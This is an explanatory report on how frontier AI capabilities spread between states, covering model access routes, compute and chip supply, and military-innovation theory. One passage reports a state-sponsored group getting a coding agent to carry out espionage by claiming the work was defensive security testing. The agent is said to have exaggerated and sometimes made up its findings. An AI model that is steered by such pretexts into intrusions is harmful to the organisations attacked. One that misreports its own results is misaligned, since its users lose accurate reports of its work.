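# What Limits the Spread of Frontier AI Capabilities Between States

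## What it means for an AI capability to spread between states

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in two countries, the United States and China, build them, and many other governments want these capabilities. The US government has started to restrict who gets the most powerful models, a nonproliferation policy like the older effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Whether such a policy can work depends on what limits other states' ability to acquire these capabilities, and governments and researchers disagree about that.

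As of late 2026, the leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading Chinese ones include Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Governments train very few models themselves. Industry produced over 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, which credits 59 notable models to the United States and 35 to China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call these two countries "producer states" and all others "dependent states." But China still trails the United States. Since 2023, every model at the top of the research group Epoch AI's capability index has been American, with Chinese models some months behind, and most of the world's AI chips have also gone to the United States. China is therefore both a producer state and a follower state, meaning one that tries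 to obtain capabilities after they have appeared elsewhere. A follower's lag is the time between a capability's first appearance elsewhere and the follower obtaining it.

### Training, weights and inference

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Developers set these weights through training. In the first stage, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust the weights slightly whenever it gets something wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of work, using less computing and much more human labor. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions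 of dollars.

When training ends, the weights are a file. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

Running a trained model is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but users ask for so many answers that by 2024 most AI computing already went to inference (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Newer models also reason at length before they answer, so extra chips for inference produce better answers as well as more of them. Two states with identical model weights can therefore have quite different capabilities if one has more chips to run the model.

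Compute is the computing power used for training and inference, in practice mostly chips in data centers. Chips differ a lot in performance, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the performance of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

### Building, copying and renting

A state can build a model, copy one, or rent access to someone else's.

Building a model gives a state the most control over it. The state, or more often a company under its laws, has the weights, the code, the data and the people who understand the code. It can retrain the model, add or remove safeguards and start on a successor, and no foreign government can switch the model off. A foreign government can still make the successor harder to build by refusing to sell chips or by attracting the researchers. Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI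 chip, and nearly all developers, including American ones, depend on it. Building is also expensive. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out that training costs the same however many people later use the model, while inference costs grow with the number of users. They conclude that mid-sized countries should pool their chips and budgets and train a model together. No such group has produced a frontier model yet.

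Copying can be legal, since some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models. According to the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the developer cannot rescind access after publication, and anyone with the file can customize the model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored on their own computers. Licenses may forbid certain uses, and Meta's Llama license rules out most military ones, but a state willing to ignore the license can keep using what it has downloaded. It can still lose access to later versions. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies in the producer states to press developers to stop publishing once open models become dangerous enough.

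Running a downloaded model also requires hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one running copy needs at least 35 of them, or about five servers. That is very little compared with a training cluster, but serving a whole government would take many copies. A state that has no chips of its own has to rent them from a foreign data center, so it remains partly dependent on other countries.

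A state that steals a model's weights gets the same thing as one that downloads them, except that the stolen model can be one the developer never meant to share. RAND, an American research organization, calls weights an AI company's "crown jewels" because the company's whole investment in data, algorithms and compute has gone into them. The developer cannot take the copy back, but it keeps the original and continues to improve it, while the stolen copy becomes outdated. Most of the knowledge of how to make the next model also stays with the developer. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, find that this knowledge is scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' minds, although they add that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

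Distillation is a looser kind of copying. A developer puts a large number of questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers, so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities without the developer ever seeing the teacher's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases in which about 1,000 examples were enough, but the students in those cases were already highly capable, after pre-training that someone had paid for. Distillation can't advance the frontier, since it needs a better model to learn from, but it can shorten a follower's lag. The follower owns the student but needs continued access to the teacher to distill further, and the teacher's owner will try to cut that off. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese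 developers of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. It also warned that a student is unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards.

Renting access to a model requires the least from a state and gives it the least control. The model stays on the provider's servers, and the customer sends it requests over the internet. A state with no chips and no AI researchers can use a better model this way than any it could download. But the provider can inspect the traffic, alter the model or close the account, and the provider's government can order it to do any of these.

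The US government did so on June 12, 2026. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the order as an "is-informed letter," which imposed a license requirement on this one company. The briefing calls the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everybody. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, had no contractual remedy.

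The government lifted the controls on June 30. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Renters lost access to the frontier for two and a half weeks, but they could still use Anthropic's other models, which were slightly behind it. A ministry that ran an open-weight model on its own chips would not have lost access to it.

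Abecassis and colleagues describe a state that cannot build frontier systems as choosing between dependency and weakness. It can adopt foreign systems and accept that the supplier may exploit its dependence, or hold back and fall behind the states that use them. Downloading a model eases this choice, though the model will be somewhat behind the best. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly think that small and middle powers can get control over inference, but that training at the leaders' pace is out of reach for nearly all of them.

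### Having a model and doing harm with it

None of this yet makes a state dangerous. A dangerous capability is an ability to do serious harm that a model supplies or makes much cheaper. Four examples cover most of what worries governments:

- cyber attack, such as finding a flaw in the software that runs a power grid and writing the code to exploit it;
- weapons development, such as guiding a laboratory past the steps where attempts to make a biological or chemical weapon usually fail;
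- battlefield use, such as sorting drone footage fast enough to pick out targets while they are still there;
- automated AI research, in which models design and run the experiments that lead to better models, so that a lead in AI could feed on itself.

In each case the model is one part of a larger arrangement. The weapons laboratory needs materials and equipment, and the army needs drones, radio links and officers who will act on the software's output. Even in purely digital work, a model does little on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, filters, web access and links to other software. Somebody has to build the system, and this work is called integration. In its broad sense, integration means fitting a model into an organization's data, tools, procedures and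 decisions until it produces results.

The best-documented case of state misuse shows that a state can do harm with a model it does not possess. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's own commercial coding agent, rather than building or copying a model, and told the agent that the work was defensive security testing. In Woodward and Rogoyski's account, the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software. The new part was the framework that the operators had written around the agent to break the campaign into tasks and run them in volume. They also had to check the agent's output by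 hand, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. Many other customers had access to the same model but had no such framework, so a state that possesses a model may still be unable to do much with it.

British and American government evaluators reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network in one of ten attempts. Anyone with the weights and a few dozen chips can run a model with this capability. Woodward and Rogoyski interpret the result as applying to weakly defended networks, and a target that patches its software promptly is harder to break into.

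It makes sense to count a capability as having spread to a state when the state can get the result by any route, rather than when a file arrives on its servers.

### What a bottleneck is

Most of the disagreement about nonproliferation comes down to which factor is the bottleneck. The word has a precise meaning: a state's bottleneck is the factor whose increase would add most to its capability while the others stay as they are. To compare factors one needs increases of a comparable size, and doubling each in turn is a simple choice. (A finance ministry might prefer to ask what the same sum of money would buy, and could get a different answer.)

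Suppose three states want to search computer networks for security holes, and all three have downloaded the same open-weight model. Suppose also that searching one network a month takes 50 chips to run enough copies of the model, and one trained team to connect it to the network and check what it finds. Each month, a state can then search as many networks as it has teams or sets of 50 chips, whichever is fewer.

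| | Chips | Teams | Networks searched per month | With twice the chips | With twice the teams | With half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 5,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| State B | 500 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| State C | 500 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The three states perform identically, but an embargo that removed half of each state's chips would affect them differently. State A is limited by trained people, so its output would not change. State B is limited by compute, so its output would fall by half. State C has no single bottleneck, since doubling either factor alone would gain it nothing, but the embargo would also halve its output. Denying a state one factor can therefore be worthwhile even when adding more of that factor would not raise its output.

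The bottleneck also depends on the task. State A's 5,000 chips are ample for searching networks, but it would need tens of thousands to pre-train a frontier model. A claim that compute is the bottleneck should therefore specify for which state and for what purpose. Real countries differ at least as much as the invented ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that sorts countries into three groups, based on whether their public cloud data centers have AI chips suited to training, only chips suited to inference, or no AI chips. A free model download helps the second group much more than the third. The example also assumes that a state can't make up for missing teams with extra chips, though real states sometimes can.

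Four factors have serious advocates as the main limit on spread. One is compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. Others emphasize access to finished models, because a state that downloads, steals or distills a model skips the most expensive step and needs only enough chips for inference. A third group points to skilled people, because much of what it takes to build and improve models is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down. The fourth factor is integration, since a state may have the chips, weights and engineers but lack organizations that can change how they work to use the model.

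## Why some military innovations spread quickly and others do not

Some weapons and ways of fighting reached most armies within a few years, while others stayed with one or two states for decades even though other states knew about them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an innovation spreads more slowly the more money it takes to adopt and the more an organization has to change to use it. He called this adoption-capacity theory. Of the four factors that might limit the spread of frontier AI, compute and access to finished models mostly affect how much money adoption takes, integration affects how much an organization has to change, and skilled people affect both.

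The theory covers "major military innovations," meaning large changes in how leading militaries fight that let them turn resources into power more efficiently. A new machine alone doesn't qualify. In 1940 France and Britain had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but Germany had worked out how to combine them in very fast attacks, and it defeated France in six weeks. The innovation was this way of fighting, known as blitzkrieg.

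An innovation starts to spread at its "demonstration point," when other states can see roughly what it does. For nuclear weapons this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Each state can then adopt the innovation, look for a way to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral. Horowitz predicts how fast an innovation will spread and which of the states that try to adopt it will succeed, but he doesn't try to explain why a state would want it.

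### Money and organizational change

Horowitz calls the money needed to adopt an innovation its financial intensity. This depends partly on the unit cost of the hardware and partly on whether commercial buyers share the cost. Railroads had great military value in the 19th century, but merchants also wanted to ship goods quickly, so dense networks appeared in many countries and no army could gain a lasting advantage from them. Stealth aircraft have no civilian buyers, so a military that wants them has to pay for all the research, but it can keep the results secret.

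The other requirement is organizational capital, a military's capacity to change its doctrine, education and training when warfare changes. Horowitz took the idea from business research, where it explains why some firms survive a change in their industry and others with similar factories don't. Organizational capital is harder to observe, and he estimates it from three things.

One factor in how quickly a military innovation spreads is how broadly an organization defines its critical task, which is what its members think their job is. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) gives the US Army in Vietnam as an example of a narrow definition. The Army had come to treat overwhelming firepower as the job itself rather than as one way to win, and it measured success by body counts, which made counterinsurgency very hard to learn. An organization that defines its job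 by the goal can change its methods more easily. Horowitz uses internal documents to judge how broadly national militaries define their critical task.

Horowitz also looks at the share of its budget a military spends on experiments, and at its age. In an old organization, many people owe their rank to skill in the existing methods, and many of them can block a change. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* (2018), he measures age as the years since the country last changed its regime or lost a major war, not simply the years since the military was founded. Presumably either event breaks up the old hierarchy.

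These measures describe how much organizational capital a state has. To estimate how much an innovation requires, Horowitz looks at how much the first adopter had. A state that tries to adopt the innovation should succeed if it has enough money and enough organizational capital, and fail if it lacks either. MIT's Erik Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, sets out what the theory predicts for each combination:

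| Money required | Organizational change required | Spread | Effect on the balance of power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Small and brief | Chemical warfare |
| High | Low | Medium | Tends to favor existing powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Threatens existing powers | Blitzkrieg, suicide bombing |
| High | High | Slow | Large and long-lasting | Carrier warfare |

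The innovations in the two middle rows spread at the same speed but have opposite effects. Horowitz told an interviewer in CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010) that expensive innovations "tend to help the rich get richer." Innovations that require reorganization are more dangerous to a leading power, because it has built its whole organization around the methods that made it a leader. They also give the first adopter a longer advantage, since rivals can't buy what they lack.

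### The aircraft carrier

Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 with HMS Furious. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it saw the carrier mainly as a way to support them, with aircraft flying ahead to spot for the guns. The American and Japanese navies came to use the carrier as a mobile airfield, whose aircraft would attack the enemy from far beyond the range of any gun. This approach transformed naval warfare in the Second World War, and the Royal Navy fell behind in carrier technology.

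Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* points out that the three navies had similar technical opportunities in aviation between the wars, and attributes the difference to their institutions. Admirals who had spent their careers on battleships ran the Royal Navy. Britain had also put all its military aircraft under the new Royal Air Force in 1918. According to *Carrier Design and Organizational Structure* (2024), from the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the air force cared more about the direct use of airpower and severely underfunded naval aviation.

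British engineers continued to improve the aircraft carrier. *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier* credits them with the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the optical landing aid, which made the modern carrier possible after 1945. The US Navy quickly adopted all three.

Organization probably doesn't explain everything here. Horowitz mentions in a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, that the United States and Japan both needed to project power across the Pacific, where there were few airfields. They therefore had a stronger reason than Britain to want aircraft carriers, and the theory leaves such reasons out.

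Later attempts to copy the Americans are better evidence for it. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. China had been working on it for two decades by 2018, when Horowitz judged that its navy was only starting to become competent. Both countries could build large warships. The hard part was launching and recovering aircraft while running the ship and coordinating with the rest of the fleet, which crews and commanders could learn only through long practice.

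Most states never tried to adopt aircraft carriers. A *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* quotes his finding that far more countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. A state that can't adopt an innovation may still find a cheaper way to reduce its value.

### Battleships, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing

Battlefleets required a moderate amount of both money and change. The dreadnought, a steel battleship armed entirely with big guns, made earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's. Germany started far behind Britain, but it had no large old fleet to convert or abandon, so it could narrow the gap in dreadnoughts.

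Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but comparatively little reorganization. A state can benefit from a few bombs without learning a new way of fighting, because even crude ones are enormously powerful. Horowitz therefore expects cost to be the main constraint, and to weaken as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience. A state can also spread the spending over many years, because a bomb is still useful if it arrives late. Cost figures can hide how much a weapons program also depends on tacit knowledge. Many states that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead.

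Suicide bombing is the opposite case, and Horowitz treats it as a military innovation for non-state groups. A bomb costs about $150 by a commonly cited estimate, but a group that adopts the tactic has to change how it recruits and trains. Traditional training teaches members to evade capture and withstand interrogation, which a suicide bomber doesn't need, and each attack kills a member the group may have spent years training.

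Horowitz expected suicide bombing to be hardest to adopt for groups that had established their methods before Hezbollah made the tactic famous in the early 1980s. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, but al-Qaeda, which had no established operational habits, did. Al-Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members, but it sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two American embassies in 1998. In Horowitz's statistical analysis of terrorist groups from 1968 to 2006, newer groups and groups with religious links to earlier adopters were more likely to adopt the tactic.

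### What the critics dispute

The suicide bombing case has drawn the most detailed criticism. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), reanalyzed it and concluded that it doesn't support the theory. They object partly to how Horowitz measured a group's age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, even if the group had dissolved long before, so a group that existed for a single year in 1983 counted as 23 years old. Age measured this way is a poor guide to how bureaucratic a group became. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity"*, add that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing formed after September 11, 2001. Their founders may have wanted to use the tactic from the start.

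The Gillis also object that Horowitz counted every group that didn't adopt suicide attacks as unable to, when many may not have wanted to. They added a measure of incentive, the number of armored vehicles per soldier in the enemy's army, on the theory that groups turn to suicide attacks when other attacks can't reach well-protected targets. When they included this measure, Horowitz's measure of organizational capital was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

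Horowitz replied that the founding date was the right thing to measure, because only groups formed before suicide bombing existed had old habits to overcome. He also argued that armored vehicles have little to do with the police stations and bases that suicide bombers usually attack. His point about habits is reasonable, but groups formed later had also seen many more suicide attacks and had more chances to imitate them. The data can't separate the two explanations, so this case is weak evidence for the theory. The Gillis don't reject the whole theory, and they say that organizational obstacles do slow the spread of other innovations.

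The theory becomes circular if analysts infer that a military had organizational capital from the fact that it adopted an innovation, because then no case could prove the theory wrong. Horowitz therefore insisted on measuring capital in the period just before an innovation appears. That is the right procedure, but it depends on good measures, and an article in the Yale Review of International Studies questions whether his are good. For example, an old organization may be rigid, or it may have lasted because it adapts well.

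An article in the Yale Review of International Studies also criticizes Horowitz for setting a very high standard for adopting the carrier, so high that France's Charles de Gaulle doesn't seem to meet it. The same problem arises with AI. Adoption could mean that a government's clerks use a chatbot or that its army has reorganized around AI, and the choice of definition largely determines how widespread AI appears to be.

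The review's other main criticism is that Horowitz explains only the supply of innovations and leaves out demand. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite being one of the poorest countries in the world, while South Korea, which is far richer, gave up its program under American protection. Horowitz answers that capacity is necessary but not the whole explanation. That is fair, but North Korea shows that a determined government can find more money than its national income would suggest.

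### Drones

The Gillis' work on drones also challenges the theory, by suggesting that money buys less than Horowitz assumed. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) argues that making advanced weapons takes laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country can't easily borrow from other fields, and that using them takes further infrastructure and organization. It examines three types of military drone and finds that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. According to the Gillis' article in The Diplomat, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), France spent about 15 years on programs to imitate American and Israeli surveillance drones. All of them failed, and in 2013 the French government decided to buy American Reapers.

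More than 80 countries had drones of some kind, but most lacked the satellites and command centers to fly one much beyond 100 kilometers. Andrea and Mauro Gilli compared counting drones to counting a country's trains without checking how much track it has. Iraq had drones but killed its own soldiers in its first strike with them.

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, argued that the drones of the time wouldn't transform war between states, since air defenses could shoot them down. But they expected drones to matter in other settings, such as domestic repression and terrorism. They also noted that China and Israel had become major exporters, and countries don't need laboratories to design a weapon if they can import it.

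Later events have cast doubt on the Gillis' forecast. They cited Turkey as a country that couldn't build its own equivalent of the Predator, an American drone that was already 20 years old. Within a few years Turkey was exporting armed drones, and since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have used cheap drones against each other in enormous numbers. The Gillis have largely kept to their view, which they and three co-authors defended again in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022).

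Part of the dispute is about which drones to count. Long-range drones with satellite links are still hard to build and operate. Small drones use parts and factories that also serve a large civilian market, and they spread quickly, as Horowitz's theory predicts. The Gillis wrongly thought these cheaper drones wouldn't matter much. Governments could make the same mistake about AI models somewhat behind the frontier.

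### Horowitz's two scenarios for AI

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which are used throughout an economy, rather than to a weapon. (Jeffrey Ding has since developed a theory of how such general-purpose technologies affect competition between great powers.) AI wasn't yet a military innovation in Horowitz's sense, because no military had changed how it fought in order to use it.

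In his first scenario, militaries mainly use the same kinds of AI as businesses. Companies in many countries have a reason to copy each other's advances, and researchers publish much of their work openly. He thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or fast followers. No country would keep a technical lead for long, so the advantage would go to whichever military reorganized best, as in 1940.

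In the second case, the most important uses are purely military. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian equivalent, and the research behind it would be secret. Even ordinary image recognition needs extra protection against hacking and deception before an army can rely on it. Leading states would keep their advantage longer, and the competition would stay mostly among the United States, China and Russia.

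The cost of computing could also slow the spread of AI, even commercial AI. Horowitz expected that if training remained too expensive for companies in most countries, capabilities would spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage. He didn't predict whether training would stay that expensive, but in his later essay he thought that falling computing costs were lowering this barrier and that most uses of AI would spread fairly easily.

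Developments since then combine parts of both scenarios. The technology is commercial, as in the first, but training a frontier model is still too expensive for companies in most countries. Open publication has continued for some strong models and stopped for others.

Horowitz analyzed narrow AI, systems built for one task, such as playing Go or recognizing objects in video. He set general AI aside, though he doubted that any country would get far enough ahead in it to lock in its lead. He was less confident in a later essay, where he thought a general system that could write other algorithms and work in many fields would give its first owner a substantial advantage. Today's frontier models write software and work in many fields, so they are closer to general AI than to the narrow systems he analyzed.

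### Where frontier models strain the theory

The theory's idea of unit cost fits ships much better than AI models. A navy has to pay nearly the full price again for a second carrier. The development cost of a frontier model is paid only once, and further copies of the weights are almost free. Financial intensity is therefore high for a state that trains its own model and much lower for one that copies somebody else's. Horowitz partly anticipated this when he noted that a trained algorithm is software and needs far less computing to run than to create.

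Heavy use still takes a lot of chips, though. The cost of adopting a model therefore depends on both how the state gets it and how much the state plans to use it.

Commercial markets can spread the use of frontier AI very quickly while leaving possession of it with a few companies. A country that bought foreign locomotives in the 19th century still had them if it later quarreled with the seller, but a customer who rents access to a model loses that access when the seller closes the account, as foreign users of Anthropic's best models found in June 2026.

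Organizational requirements vary even more, because they depend on what the state does with the model. Horowitz's examples from 2018 show this. Project Maven, an American military program that uses AI to analyze drone video, was comparatively easy to adopt because it threatened nobody's rank and left the rest of the military as it was. Replacing piloted fighters with swarms of cheap drones would be much harder for an air force run by fighter pilots. Software for managing battles would require new specialties and new rules for promotion. With narrow AI, these would have been separate systems, and an analyst could have given each its own row in the table. A single frontier model might contribute to all of them, and also to a small hacking team that has hardly any hierarchy to reorganize.

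Generality also makes Horowitz's two scenarios harder to separate. A military might start from a commercial model and keep secret only the data, software and procedures it adds. Rivals could then obtain the underlying model fairly easily but still struggle to copy the complete system.

The speed of AI development also makes Horowitz's theory harder to apply. He based it on mature innovations and acknowledged in 2018 that AI was too new to fit it neatly. Navies had decades to learn carrier warfare, while AI developers now replace their best models within months. A slow organization may finish adapting to one model after several better ones have appeared. If its procedures are well designed, it can switch to a newer model without replacing them, but it then depends on continued access to new models.

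The theory suggests that withholding a model matters most for nonproliferation when a small group could use it without much reorganization, because little else would hold the group back. If a use requires an army to change how it trains, promotes and commands people, a state could have the weights for years before gaining much military power from them.

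## The case that computing power is the limit

Horowitz thought the cost of computing could slow the spread of AI. Some American analysts think computing power is the main limit, because very few states can make advanced AI chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the strongest version of this argument in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. McGuire writes that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so the American lead rests on computing power alone. The compute used to train a frontier model has grown about fourfold a year since 2018. A state whose chip supply grows more slowly than that falls further behind every year, however good its researchers are.

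Lennart Heim, then at RAND, expected a slower effect. In *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk interview from around the end of 2024, he said that cutting off a country's chip supply doesn't immediately stop it from training a good model, because it can usually gather enough chips for one more run. The damage builds over several years, because a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving users, and a shortage in one of these areas makes the others worse.

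### What developers do with chips

Training takes the most chips at once. Heim said that systems at the time used around 20,000 chips and that later ones might need millions. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and they need very fast connections because a chip sits idle while it waits for data.

Before a big training run, researchers test many designs at a smaller scale. Heim argues that methods that save compute often come from running many of these experiments rather than from a sudden good idea. If he's right, a developer with few chips will also discover fewer ways to save compute.

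Developers earn their money from inference, so one that can serve only a tenth as many users has less revenue to spend on chips for the next model. It also collects less data on how people use the current one. Developers also use inference in training, where existing models write practice material for new models and grade the new models' output.

Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, described this competition for chips at a Beijing conference in January 2026. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that he said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones and were putting huge amounts of it into next-generation research, while Chinese labs were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand."

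### Two states with the same model

Suppose two states have the same model weights, but one has 100,000 H100-equivalent chips and the other has 10,000. A single question gets an equally good answer in either state. Suppose also that each state needs 8,000 chips to serve its companies and government offices, and that training a successor model takes 5 million chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day).

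| | Chip-rich state | Chip-poor state |
|---|---|---|
| Total chips | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips serving everyday users | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chips left over | 92,000 | 2,000 |
| Time to train a successor | 100 days on 50,000 chips | 2,500 days on 2,000 chips |
| Chips free for experiments meanwhile | 42,000 | 0 |

The chip-rich state has ten times as many chips in total but 46 times as many left over. It can train a new model in a little over three months and run experiments at the same time. The chip-poor state would need almost seven years, and its new model would be obsolete long before then. It could free up chips by serving fewer users, but then it would lose some of the benefit of the model it already has.

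The state with more chips can also get more out of the model it already has by making more attempts at each problem. If the model solves a hard problem in 10 percent of its attempts, ten attempts will produce at least one solution about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the state can tell which one worked. It's easy to tell whether attack code works, but much harder to tell which of ten strategic forecasts is right.

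Heim compares extra compute to extra staff, since ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI agents. The extra agents matter most if they do AI research. But ten times as many agents won't finish a project ten times sooner if each step depends on the result of the one before. And 10,000 chips are ample for a task that needs only a few copies of the model, such as breaking into one network.

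### Why advanced chips are scarce

An AI chip has logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and stacks of very fast memory beside them. China has trouble with nearly every step of making these chips.

**Lithography.** A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and export controls keep them out of China. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses an older kind of machine and prints a layer in several passes to get finer detail, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese companies to have their own advanced machines until after 2030.

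**Fabrication.** The best mass-production process at China's SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the one Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's from a similar process. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, and Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made the logic dies smaller in its newest chip, the Ascend 950.

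High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that supplies data to the logic dies very quickly. Inference depends on it heavily because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly as the model generates an answer. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory manufacturer, CXMT, is only starting to make HBM in quantity. Half of the AI chips Huawei produces in 2026 will probably use slower memory.

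**Chip design.** In theory, Nvidia's B300 can do almost seven times as many calculations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950. Denser transistors explain only part of this gap, and the rest comes from differences such as larger dies, higher power and better circuit design. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting 8,192 chips in its newest system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed, but distant chips in Huawei's system share connections that can become congested. The performance of Huawei's system therefore depends on software that keeps most traffic between neighboring chips.

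Developers have used and improved Nvidia's CUDA software for well over a decade. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and developers have complained of crashes and poor documentation. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Memory is Huawei's bottleneck now, but as Chinese memory production grows, the performance of Huawei's chips will increasingly become the bottleneck instead. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and does 2.7 times as much computing with each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028, growth in Chinese memory production should reduce the first ratio to 11, but Nvidia's faster chips should raise the second to 9, so Nvidia would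 still have about 100 times as much computing power.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent.

Those other countries can't make advanced chips either, but most can buy them if they have the money and Washington agrees, whereas compute limits China mainly because of what it can't make or import. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

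Huawei still depends heavily on foreign components in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the company would make 1.5 million chips that year, based on how many each source of memory could support. Those chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million are equivalent to 23 million. This puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would be around 1 percent through 2028. The estimate roughly agrees with McGuire's assumption in December 2025 that Huawei would make one to two million chips in 2026, though both rely heavily on the companies' own plans. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei has since accelerated its plans.

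These figures compare two companies rather than two countries. Nvidia sells to many countries, and both the United States and China have other chip designers. H100-equivalents also measure only calculation speed, so they are a better guide to training than to inference. Huawei's chips compare somewhat better on memory speed.

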